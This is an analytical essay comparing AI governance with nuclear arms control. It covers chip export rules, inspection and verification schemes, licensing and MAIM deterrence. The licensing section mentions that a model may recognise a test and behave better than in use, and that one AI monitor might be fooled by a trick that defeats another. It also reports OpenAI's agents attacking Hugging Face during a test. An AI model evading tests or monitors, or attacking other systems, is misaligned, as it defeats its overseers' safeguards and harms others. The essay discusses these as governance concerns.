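Once Chinese companies could no longer buy the best chips, they bought computing power from data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, which became some of the largest chip importers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). For years this appeared to be legal, because the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that a company renting out computing power was not exporting anything, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

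On 16 November 2026 the bureau released a rule to close this route. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of processing power. The limit is the full power of about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule can also apply to chips already in place if their owner later rents them to a Chinese company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", which is hard to reconcile with Huang's view that China has plenty of compute.

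Finally, once someone has copied a model's weights, limiting their access to chips can restrict how many copies of the model they run at once, but it can't take the model away from them.

### A limit that weakens every year

The difference that does most damage to the uranium comparison is that the amount of compute needed for a given result keeps falling. Researchers find better ways to train models, so a later model can match an earlier one with fewer operations, the single arithmetical steps that a chip carries out. If a result takes *C* operations today and methods improve by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years it takes

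*C* / *r*^*t*.

Suppose a model with some dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations to train, the level at which California's 2025 law on frontier AI begins to apply. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the same result will take 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, after three years. If they become six times as efficient each year, it will take 10^26 / 216, or about 4.6 × 10^23.

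The table converts these numbers into time, assuming that an H200 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum. Several Chinese companies have received about 10,000 H200s each, and 750 is roughly the limit in the November rule.

| | Operations needed | Time on 10,000 H200s | Time on 750 H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 290 days | 10.6 years |
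| After three years at threefold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 11 days | 143 days |
| After three years at sixfold | 4.6 × 10^23 | 32 hours | 18 days |

A company that rented 750 chips today would need more than ten years to train this model, so the limit looks strict. In three years, the same 750 chips might train it in five months or less. If bomb design improved threefold a year, the IAEA's 25-kilogram figure would have to fall below one kilogram over the same period.

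A government could lower its limit every year to keep up, but the limit would apply to more and more people. In the sixfold case, a hundred H200s could train the model in four and a half months, and many universities and medium-sized firms could afford that many.

Nobody knows precisely how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance is falling. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, compared language models released between 2012 and 2023 and estimated that it had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. The estimate ranged from five to 14 months, so over three years the compute needed could fall to a sixth of what it was, or to about a 150th. The paper measured how well models predicted text, which is only a rough guide to whether a model can do something dangerous. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that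 much of the measured gain appears only in very large training runs and that small models have improved more slowly. If so, a limit on small users would last longer than the table suggests.

Huang told Patel that most advances in AI had come from better algorithms and not just from hardware. Ho and colleagues found that algorithms had contributed a great deal, but that growth in compute had contributed even more. Compute also still matters when algorithms improve, because a company with ten times as many chips as its rival can use the same new method to train a stronger model, or run ten times as many copies.

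Each side in the interview therefore argued somewhat at odds with its own position on the analogy. Huang rejected the comparison with uranium, but he argued as though compute had a similar threshold, which China had "already reached" and beyond which more chips would make little difference. Patel proposed the comparison but denied that compute had such a threshold, because "any marginal compute is helpful". Patel is more likely to be right about this, which makes his analogy weaker than he thought. A country with enough uranium for a few bombs can threaten its neighbours even if a rival has thousands, but a country with a tenth of its rival's compute is behind in AI and may remain so for as long as the gap lasts.

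Chip controls are better at preserving a country's lead than at denying a capability to others. Trump seemed to see them this way in November 2026, when he suggested that the United States might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. That reasoning wouldn't apply to weapons-grade uranium, which is as useful for a bomb three years after it is produced as when it was new.

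## Could AI be inspected and licensed as nuclear technology is?

Inspectors can normally enter a country only with its government's consent, whereas the United States can stop selling chips to China without China's agreement. Business leaders who want nuclear-style inspections of AI are therefore asking rival governments to reach an agreement, and the terms they want have changed since 2023.

### What business leaders have asked for

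Altman, Brockman and Sutskever (2023) wrote in *Open AI's Statement on the Governance of Superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. This international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether companies met safety standards and restrict how widely they deployed a model, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*. The Decoder reported that the three men thought stopping superintelligence altogether would take a "global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. Quartz noted that they left the first step to the companies.

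Gates made a similar suggestion that July, in a passage Slashdot quoted. He reasoned that the non-proliferation regime, despite its faults, had "prevented the all-out nuclear war" his generation feared (Pringle, 2023, *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons*). This gives the regime too much credit. The war his generation feared was between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the IAEA never had the power to limit either country's weapons. Fear of retaliation probably did more to prevent that war. The regime more plausibly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries.

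In August 2026 Gates proposed a new global organisation that would borrow from nuclear inspection, aviation rules and the agreements protecting the ozone layer (Gates, 2026, *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates*). He had argued against a pause in AI development in 2023, but now said he would "likely support" a credible plan for a worldwide slowdown, though he didn't expect one (quoted in Gizmodo, *Bill Gates Warns Humanity About AI*).

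Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for common standards for testing models, a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents, and ways for states to verify each other's commitments, according to Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’*. Altman said more generally that countries that "don't always like each other very much" had cooperated over powerful technologies before, as quoted in Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

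Amodei asked for less than Altman and colleagues had in 2023, and only verification would require a government to admit inspectors. But a narrow ban may not achieve much without verification. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 but provides for no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme for years after joining it.

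The American government rejected even the general idea. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he opposed any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said countries should build their own institutions and share good practice, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). China's ambassador called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation.

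### How the IAEA checks a country

Safeguards aim to deter countries from making weapons by detecting any misuse of nuclear material early, as AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) explains.

1. The government declares all its nuclear material and gives the agency the designs of the plants that handle it.
2. Each plant keeps accounts of what arrives, what leaves and what is in stock, and the government sends reports to the agency.
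3. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. They count and weigh items, take samples, and check the seals and cameras they left on the previous visit.
4. If something is wrong and the government can't explain it, the agency's board of 35 countries can declare a breach and report it to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

The accounting in the third step comes down to one sum:

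material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

Suppose a plant that separates plutonium starts the year with 500 kilograms, receives 8,000, ships 7,900 and ends with 590. Ten kilograms are missing, which is more than the 8 kilograms the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. But if the plant can measure what passes through it only to within 1 per cent, the accounts could be wrong by 80 kilograms even if nothing was stolen. The largest plants have this problem, so inspectors there rely heavily on cameras, seals and frequent visits.

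AI chips come in whole units, so an inspector could account for them more exactly than for plutonium. But the inspector could not tell from the count what anyone had used them for.

The IAEA also has fewer powers than the agency that Altman and colleagues described.

| Power proposed for an AI agency in 2023 | Does the IAEA have it? |
|---|---|
| Inspect systems | Yes, where a country has agreed to inspection |
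| Require audits | Yes, of nuclear material |
| Test compliance with safety standards | It publishes standards and reviews plants on request, but national regulators enforce the rules |
| Restrict deployment | No |

### What the inspectors missed and what they found

In the 1980s inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear site at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in order. Iraq was also working on enrichment at the site, in buildings the inspectors had no routine right to enter. They learned how large the programme was only after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and lets them test dust and soil for traces of secret work. Most countries have accepted it, but a country can refuse.

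Inspectors did much better in North Korea. In 1992 the government said it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the inspectors' samples showed that it had done so several times. When they asked to see two more sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board reported the breach to the Security Council, which urged the country to reconsider. The inspectors had detected the deception but could not stop North Korea from testing a bomb thirteen years later, in 2006.

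The inspectors were also right about Iraq in March 2003, when they reported no evidence that it had revived its nuclear programme. The United States invaded that month, and its own searches later confirmed the inspectors' finding.

An AI inspectorate could face both difficulties. Its inspectors might see only the data centres a government had declared, and if they did find a forbidden model, they would depend on the Security Council to act. The United States and China, the two countries most likely to be training such a model, each have a veto on the Council.

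### What countries got for agreeing

Countries accepted these inspections as part of a bargain. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons for the time being, and the others promised never to acquire any and to let the IAEA check. In return, they kept the right to use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, with help from countries that already had it. The five also promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

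Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and India has long objected that the treaty permanently allows only some countries to have nuclear weapons.

The bargain was possible because a country could give up nuclear weapons and keep nuclear power. An equivalent promise on AI would be not to train models above some threshold, but the most powerful models may be both the most dangerous and the most useful for medicine and industry. A country that promised not to train them would depend on American or Chinese companies for much more than its defence. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the biggest risk was an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else, as quoted in dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026).

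The United States and China could offer other countries cheap and guaranteed access to their models, as the fuel bank does for reactor fuel. But a country could store uranium for years, whereas if it relied on a model running on an American company's servers, the company could cut off access within hours.

### Twenty-five years from the bomb to the treaty

The first plan for international control was much bolder than the IAEA. In March 1946 the American government published the Acheson–Lilienthal report, named after Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who chaired the group of consultants that wrote it. Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas, and three of the five consultants were executives from Monsanto, General Electric and New Jersey Bell Telephone.

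The consultants concluded that inspection alone would fail. If countries ran their own uranium mines and enrichment plants, inspectors would have to prove that nobody was cheating, and rivals would never fully believe them. The consultants therefore proposed that an international authority own the mines and run the dangerous plants. A government that wanted a bomb would then have to seize a plant, which everyone would notice, and other countries would have about a year to respond.

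President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added the conditions that violators must be punished and that no country could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban and destroy the weapons first and discuss controls afterwards. Neither side would make the first concession. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted.

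A different order of steps might not have saved the plan, because Stalin had made the bomb a top priority in August 1945 and was unlikely to let foreigners run Soviet mines. Both sides' attitudes have returned in the discussion of AI. Trump told the UN General Assembly that America was leading China "by a lot" and would keep it that way. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, as saying that the Chinese naturally see American proposals to limit a technology "as being a trap".

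Governments then settled for weaker controls. President Eisenhower proposed an agency to promote peaceful nuclear technology in 1953, and the IAEA opened in 1957. At first it could inspect only the materials and plants that countries had placed under its supervision. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, extended inspection to all of a country's nuclear materials and plants.

It therefore took 12 years from Hiroshima to found the agency and 25 to bring the treaty into force. At the same pace, counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, an AI agency would open in 2034 and a treaty would take effect in 2047. Gates says that the institutions he wants would take years to build and that governments should start at once. Diplomats could move faster now that they have the nuclear example to copy. Even so, an agency founded in 2034 would come too late for the dangers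 that Coxon expects before 2030.

### Does control need a disaster first?

At Davos in January 2024, Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said the world should avoid a "Hiroshima moment" for AI. He wanted people to deal with the dangers before anything went badly wrong. A more pessimistic view is that governments will accept controls only after a serious accident or attack.

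Hiroshima is weak evidence that a disaster would lead governments to agree on controls. The Baruch Plan's negotiators all knew what the bomb could do, and they still failed to agree. The bombing also made Stalin hurry to build his own bomb. An AI disaster might likewise make governments hurry to develop the technology if it showed them how powerful it was.

Smaller shocks have often led to modest agreements. In 1962 the Cuban missile crisis nearly caused a nuclear war, and the following year Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests. After the reactor explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, governments took only five months to agree on a convention requiring early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. In both cases governments could see what had gone wrong and what would help.

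The shock doesn't have to kill anyone. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, causing no immediate deaths. The political scientist David Victor told KPBS, in *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, that reactor owners then realised their industry was "no better than its worst performer", since an accident at one company could turn the public against all of them. They began inspecting one another's plants, at first under an informal, non-binding arrangement.

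AI companies may now be in a similar position. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 hurt nobody, but Delangue described it to the Security Council two months later. A frightening accident may be enough to start people talking, in which case Benioff's hope of acting before a Hiroshima is realistic. But rival governments would have to concede much more to accept inspection of their laboratories than to maintain a hotline.

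### Could inspectors find a forbidden training run?

Ian Stewart, a non-proliferation specialist, argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in June 2023 that the IAEA might not be the best template for regulating AI. One common objection to copying the IAEA is that an AI model is a file, which is much harder to find than uranium.

The usual reply is that inspectors should look at the hardware during training, when a large model needs thousands of chips. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a small record derived from the weights in its memory, and the owner would keep a full history of every large training run, including the code and data. Inspectors would read the records from a random sample of chips and ask the owner which run each record came from. They would then repeat a short stretch of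 that run to check that it produces the same record. If the owner had lied about what it was training, the records would not match.

The sample can be surprisingly small. If a forbidden run uses a fraction *f* of a country's declared chips, and inspectors check *n* chips at random, the chance that they check at least one from that run is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent, for a forbidden run. Checking 299 chips would give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the 10,000. If the run used only 750 chips, they would have to check about 4,000 for the same chance.

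But this method fails if the country never declared the chips, just as inspectors missed what Iraq never declared. Ten thousand H200s, with their servers and cooling, need perhaps 13 megawatts, about as much as a large factory. A government could probably hide them unless inspectors knew how many chips it had bought or made. A forbidden training run would also get easier to hide each year, as better training methods reduced the number of chips needed.

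Mauricio Baker compared AI with three kinds of nuclear agreement in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He concluded that checking large-scale AI development could become about as manageable as checking nuclear arms has been, provided that governments prepared for it. They would need reliable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and an early system that, though incomplete, could be extended quickly if they later chose to. In 2025 he and several colleagues described six largely independent ways to check data centres, including security features built into the chips, separate devices that monitor them, and programmes to protect whistleblowers. Anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat all six at once. Baker has shown that verification is a plausible engineering project, but much of the technology still needs development.

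### Companies, secrets and disagreement about the danger

Private ownership is a smaller obstacle to inspecting frontier AI than it seems, since the IAEA already inspects privately owned nuclear plants. International inspectors also visit commercial chemical factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Companies accept these inspections because their governments have signed the agreements and made them law.

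AI companies would worry more about theft than chemical companies do, because a chemical inspector learns something about a factory's process, but someone who copied a frontier model's weights would have the company's main product. Arms-control officials have solved a milder version of this problem. Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and X-rayed departing cargo to tell permitted missiles from banned ones without seeing the rest of the design. Shavit's method would similarly let inspectors compare records without taking the weights away.

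A harder objection is that governments don't agree about the danger of AI. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times. The American government has since come to oppose a global regulator. In 1946, governments agreed that nuclear weapons were dangerous and still couldn't agree on how to control them. Better chips and cleverer sampling would make cheating on an AI agreement harder to hide, but wouldn't give either government a reason to sign one.

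### Licensing a model like a power plant

On 3 October 2026 David Robinson explained in The Atlantic why he had resigned from OpenAI, where he had overseen safety reports for 12 model launches. *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, in The Indian Express, reported that he criticised the company for releasing systems and then strengthening the safeguards when problems appeared. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow planning, so that one human error could not cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI replied that it already paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down.

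The headline of Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* goes slightly further than the passages the article quotes, which describe how a company should run itself. But nuclear plants are careful partly because regulators require it. An American company can't operate a reactor until it has persuaded the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the reactor is safe. One government can place this burden of proof on companies without a treaty.

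Licensing does need a measurable standard. The commission's usual benchmark is that a reactor's core should suffer serious damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Engineers estimate this by listing what could start an accident and which protections would then have to fail. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and each of two separate cooling systems fails one time in 100, the chance of all three in a given year is

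1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million.

The calculation is valid only if the protections fail independently. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami flooded most of the emergency generators. AI safeguards could also share a weakness. If a company uses one model to monitor another, a trick that gets past the first safeguard might also get past the second.

Nobody has a comparable figure for an AI model, or decades of records on its parts. A developer could try to get such a figure by testing. If a model behaves safely in *n* independent trials, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in a million would therefore take about 3 million trials without a failure. Testing at this scale is much easier with software than with reactors, since a company can run a model millions of times. But the result applies only to situations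 like those in the tests. Unlike a reactor, a model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in use, a risk Robinson warned about.

A regulator would also have to decide when a company needs the licence. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a licence required only before public release would have come too late. Reactor builders have traditionally needed one permit to build and another to operate. An AI company could similarly need permission to train a model above a certain size, then to give it tools and internet access, and finally to sell it.

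Until someone can measure the danger, the regulator might have to judge the company's precautions instead. It could require tested barriers around the computers, an independent team with the power to stop a run, and reports of every near miss. These measures would fall short of the proof regulators expect for a reactor, but they would cover much of what Robinson wanted. The AI Now Institute argues that governments are weakening nuclear regulation itself to supply AI with electricity, partly by using AI to speed up licensing.

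### Where Washington and Beijing stood in November 2026

Licensing in one country would not cover foreign models, so a great deal still depends on cooperation between the United States and China. They first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023. In November 2024 they agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

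After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In separate statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments promised another exchange by the end of November. The Chinese statement uses the term "AI", while the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

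On 11 November the Russian state agency Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said the American and Chinese governments were establishing the channel and expected to share good practice on testing advanced models before release.

A warning channel resembles the hotline of 1963 or the accident convention of 1986 more than it does the IAEA, because each government decides what to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that even for this, each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September agreement might already be close to the most the two governments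 could manage.

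## Is the competition to build AI like the nuclear arms race?

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, but each still wants to be ahead. Some business leaders use the nuclear arms race to argue about what the United States should do, and they reach opposite conclusions. Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, wants the United States to build AI weapons quickly. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI when they wrote about this, think that any country racing to build superintelligence would provoke an attack.

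### Karp's case for AI weapons

In the spring of 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in developing more powerful models. In *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, a New York Times essay published that July, Karp (2023) replied that a halt would be a mistake because America's adversaries would carry on. He wrote that "an arms race of a different kind" had begun, and that a country needs a credible threat of force to negotiate well. He also acknowledged the dangers of AI, and wanted barriers to stop AI programs from connecting themselves to power grids, air traffic control and military networks.

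Karp ended with Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt. He described it as urging Roosevelt to explore building a nuclear weapon, "and quickly", but the letter was much more tentative. He also acknowledged that Palantir had a stake in the debate, because American and allied forces use its software to select targets.

Karp and his colleague Zamiska went further in a February 2025 book, calling for a new Manhattan Project in which the government and the technology industry would build AI for the armed forces. They complained that the Pentagon had requested only $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, about 0.2 per cent of its proposed budget, and predicted that software would be the deterrent of this century, as the bomb was of the last. The Nation (2025) criticised the book as support for a new global arms race.

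The prediction about deterrence is doubtful. A nuclear missile deters because it is very hard to stop and can destroy a city. Drones and targeting software make an army better at fighting, as radar did, but an enemy can shoot the drones down or buy its own.

Karp also moves too easily from weapons to AI in general. He may be right that an army without AI would lose to one with it, but the pause he opposed was on training more powerful general models. Palantir could have kept writing military software with existing models. To show that the pause would endanger the United States, he needed to show that the next generation of models would matter greatly in war and that rivals would build them first.

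### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all intellectual work. The commission wanted the government to offer long-term contracts to AI, cloud and data-centre companies. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, also advised Karp.

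The executive order that launched President Trump's Genesis Mission in November 2025 compares the mission's urgency and ambition with those of the Manhattan Project, but the mission's aim is to speed up scientific research. The order gives the work to the Department of Energy, whose laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project. The department is to connect its supercomputers with government scientific data and train AI models to help with research on, for example, new materials and nuclear fusion. This could help American industry compete, but a better fusion reactor wouldn't threaten China the way a bomb would.

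Schmidt and Wang oppose the kind of project the commission wanted. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that other countries would try to stop the United States from building AI that could dominate them. The project's site would need so many chips and so much electricity that satellites could easily find it, and rivals would have a strong reason to disable it.

Spies would probably discover a secret AI project too. The original Manhattan Project hid its work from the American public but not from Stalin. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, concluded that the main ideas would leak even with security as tight as Los Alamos's, so rival teams would stay close behind. The leader would then have little time to make its system safe before someone else built one.

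### What mutual assured destruction requires

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose to prevent such a dash with a new form of deterrence, which they compare to mutual assured destruction. That policy took time to develop. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe how the United States first tried to preserve its advantage by building more weapons. As the Soviet Union caught up, American planners began to rely on a "second strike", the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. By the early 1960s the United States had lost much of its advantage, and its policy shifted to mutual assured destruction.

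A country can launch a second strike only if some of its weapons survive the first. If it has 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 95 per cent of them, it still has 50, enough to wreck the attacker's largest cities. Both superpowers therefore put missiles in submarines, which are hard to find, and in concrete silos.

The victim must also recognise the attack. Satellites can detect the heat of a missile launch, and radar can track the warheads. These systems have produced false alarms, but a large attack would be hard to mistake for anything else once the warheads landed.

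Finally, the attacker has to believe the threat. Let *V* be what it would gain if nobody retaliated, *C* what it would lose if somebody did, and *p* the chance of retaliation. Attacking looks worthwhile only if

(1 − *p*)*V* > *pC*, or *p* < *V* / (*V* + *C*).

If retaliation would harm an attacker 99 times as much as victory would benefit it, a chance of retaliation just above 1 per cent should be enough to deter an attack. This helps explain why deterrence could work even though nobody knew whether a president would retaliate.

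Each side also had to leave itself vulnerable. A country with a very good missile defence might think it could attack and survive retaliation, so in 1972 the superpowers signed a treaty that strictly limited such defences. The United States withdrew from it in 2002. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

### Sabotage instead of retaliation

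The proposed AI version of mutual assured destruction is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country with sole control of superintelligence could overpower its rivals, perhaps by finding a way to neutralise their nuclear weapons. The country might also lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Its rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

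"Superintelligence Strategy" describes escalating steps a government could take to stop a rival's AI project. The government would start with spying and covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack the computers or their power supply, then bomb the data centres, and finally threaten targets that had nothing to do with AI. Each step would give the rival a chance to stop.

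| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual assured AI malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| When a country acts | After a nuclear attack | Before a rival's project succeeds |
| What it has to detect | Missiles and explosions | Progress inside a company or laboratory |
| What keeps the threat credible | Weapons that can survive an attack | AI projects that remain open to attack |
| What the other side loses | Its cities | A project, or some time, unless the conflict spreads |

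Critics have focused on these differences. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, a nuclear attack, but MAIM does not. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM is a form of pre-emption, so critics shouldn't judge it by the standards of retaliation. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

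This reply is fair, but it gives up much of the support the nuclear comparison seemed to offer. If MAIM isn't retaliation, eighty years without nuclear war are not evidence that it would work. The relevant history is attacks on nuclear programmes. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Syria didn't rebuild its reactor, but Iraq expanded its secret work on enrichment.

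None of these countries had nuclear weapons. The United States did not attack the Soviet programme during its four-year monopoly on the bomb. In 1963 and 1964 American officials studied an attack on China's nuclear sites but decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that superintelligence would be a far greater threat than a first Chinese bomb, and that sabotage by computer is less provocative than an air raid. But an American or Chinese leader who bombed the other's data centres would be attacking a nuclear power, and the record suggests leaders are very reluctant to do that.

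### Would sabotage be enough?

Sabotaging an AI project by computer might not delay it much. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged Iran's enrichment centrifuges around 2010. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from a research institute that wants to halt frontier AI development, estimates that Stuxnet affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If an AI project six months from completion lost 11 per cent of its chips and the rest worked at the same pace, it would finish about three weeks late. Even losing half of them would delay it by only six months. Developers who noticed tampering with a model could also return to an earlier saved copy.

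Soon after the proposal appeared, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND, an American policy institute, raised a related objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They pointed out that a country that stops its own programme loses about as much as it would if the programme were sabotaged, so it may prefer to continue and risk sabotage.

When the formula for nuclear deterrence is applied to MAIM, *C* might be only the money spent on the project, while *V* could be control of the world's most powerful technology. If a government thinks *V* is nine times *C*, the threat deters it only if sabotage has at least a 90 per cent chance of success. MIRI concludes that countries might have to threaten much wider attacks to make *C* high enough, which would make war more likely. It also notes that governments often avoid risks that such a calculation would favour taking.

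Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. A government that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection and may choose safer research methods to avoid provoking its rivals. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also predicts that deterrence would slow AI rather than stop it permanently, but argues that this is an advantage because both countries would slow down instead of racing each other.

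Nuclear-armed submarines make nuclear war less likely because an enemy can't destroy them in a first strike. But if an AI project could resist every cyberattack, rivals could stop it only with missiles, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* describes as dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend against protecting projects so heavily, but they also want companies to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing their models. Many of the measures that prevent theft would also prevent sabotage by rivals.

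### Could a rival see it coming?

The MAIM paper does suggest treating it as grounds for sabotage if a country puts a huge fleet of AI systems to work designing the next generation without human researchers. MIRI objects that companies could approach this gradually, with AI doing a little more of the research each month, so that no particular step would seem to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threshold. But a government knows that shutting down another country's power grid is hostile, while a company might not think it unusual to let its models write more of its code.

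There may also be little time to react. Some critics think that fully automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say it would take months or years in most projections. No one has observed this process, so neither estimate has been tested.

Jason Ross Arnold makes a more general objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but they may miss a better training method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that it said it had trained for much less money than American companies spent, and senior American officials said they were surprised. A government could also make the opposite mistake, seeing a rival buy chips for an ordinary cloud service and thinking it was preparing to rush to build superintelligence.

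Even good intelligence services could raise mostly false alarms if real attempts to build superintelligence were rare. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a rival is rushing to build it. The intelligence services detect 90% of real attempts and raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years. Over 200 years, there would be 10 real attempts, 9 correct alarms and 19 false ones. About two-thirds of the alarms would be false, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually hit a harmless project.

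Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage would persuade countries to accept them. MIRI calls this circular, because a country would need the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. MIRI would rather set the limit much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can observe more easily, though this would also block many harmless uses.

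As an alternative, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to keep making progress through a crisis. Like a missile silo, this would protect a country's own capability rather than attack a rival's. If a country could withstand whatever a rival's new system did, coming second would be less frightening and coming first would be worth less. In the formula, resilience reduces *V*, so a weaker threat would be enough. But resilience would probably do little against a superintelligence that could defeat any defence.

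### A race to where?

The Manhattan Project had a clear endpoint, which was a working bomb. *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025), published by the American security institute CNAS, argues that AI has no such endpoint. Countries will benefit from AI by using it well in schools, factories and armies over many years, and a country that trained the best model could still fall behind in using it. In August 2025 the Chinese government set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption for AI devices and agents by 2027, which suggests that use across the economy is at least one of its main goals.

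Hatz found that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole because AI is a general-purpose technology, though they accept that there could be a race in military AI. If a Chinese company uses AI to find a cancer drug, American patients can benefit, whereas a new Chinese warhead is only a threat to Americans. Treating all of AI as a weapon could therefore lead governments to block exchanges that would help both countries.

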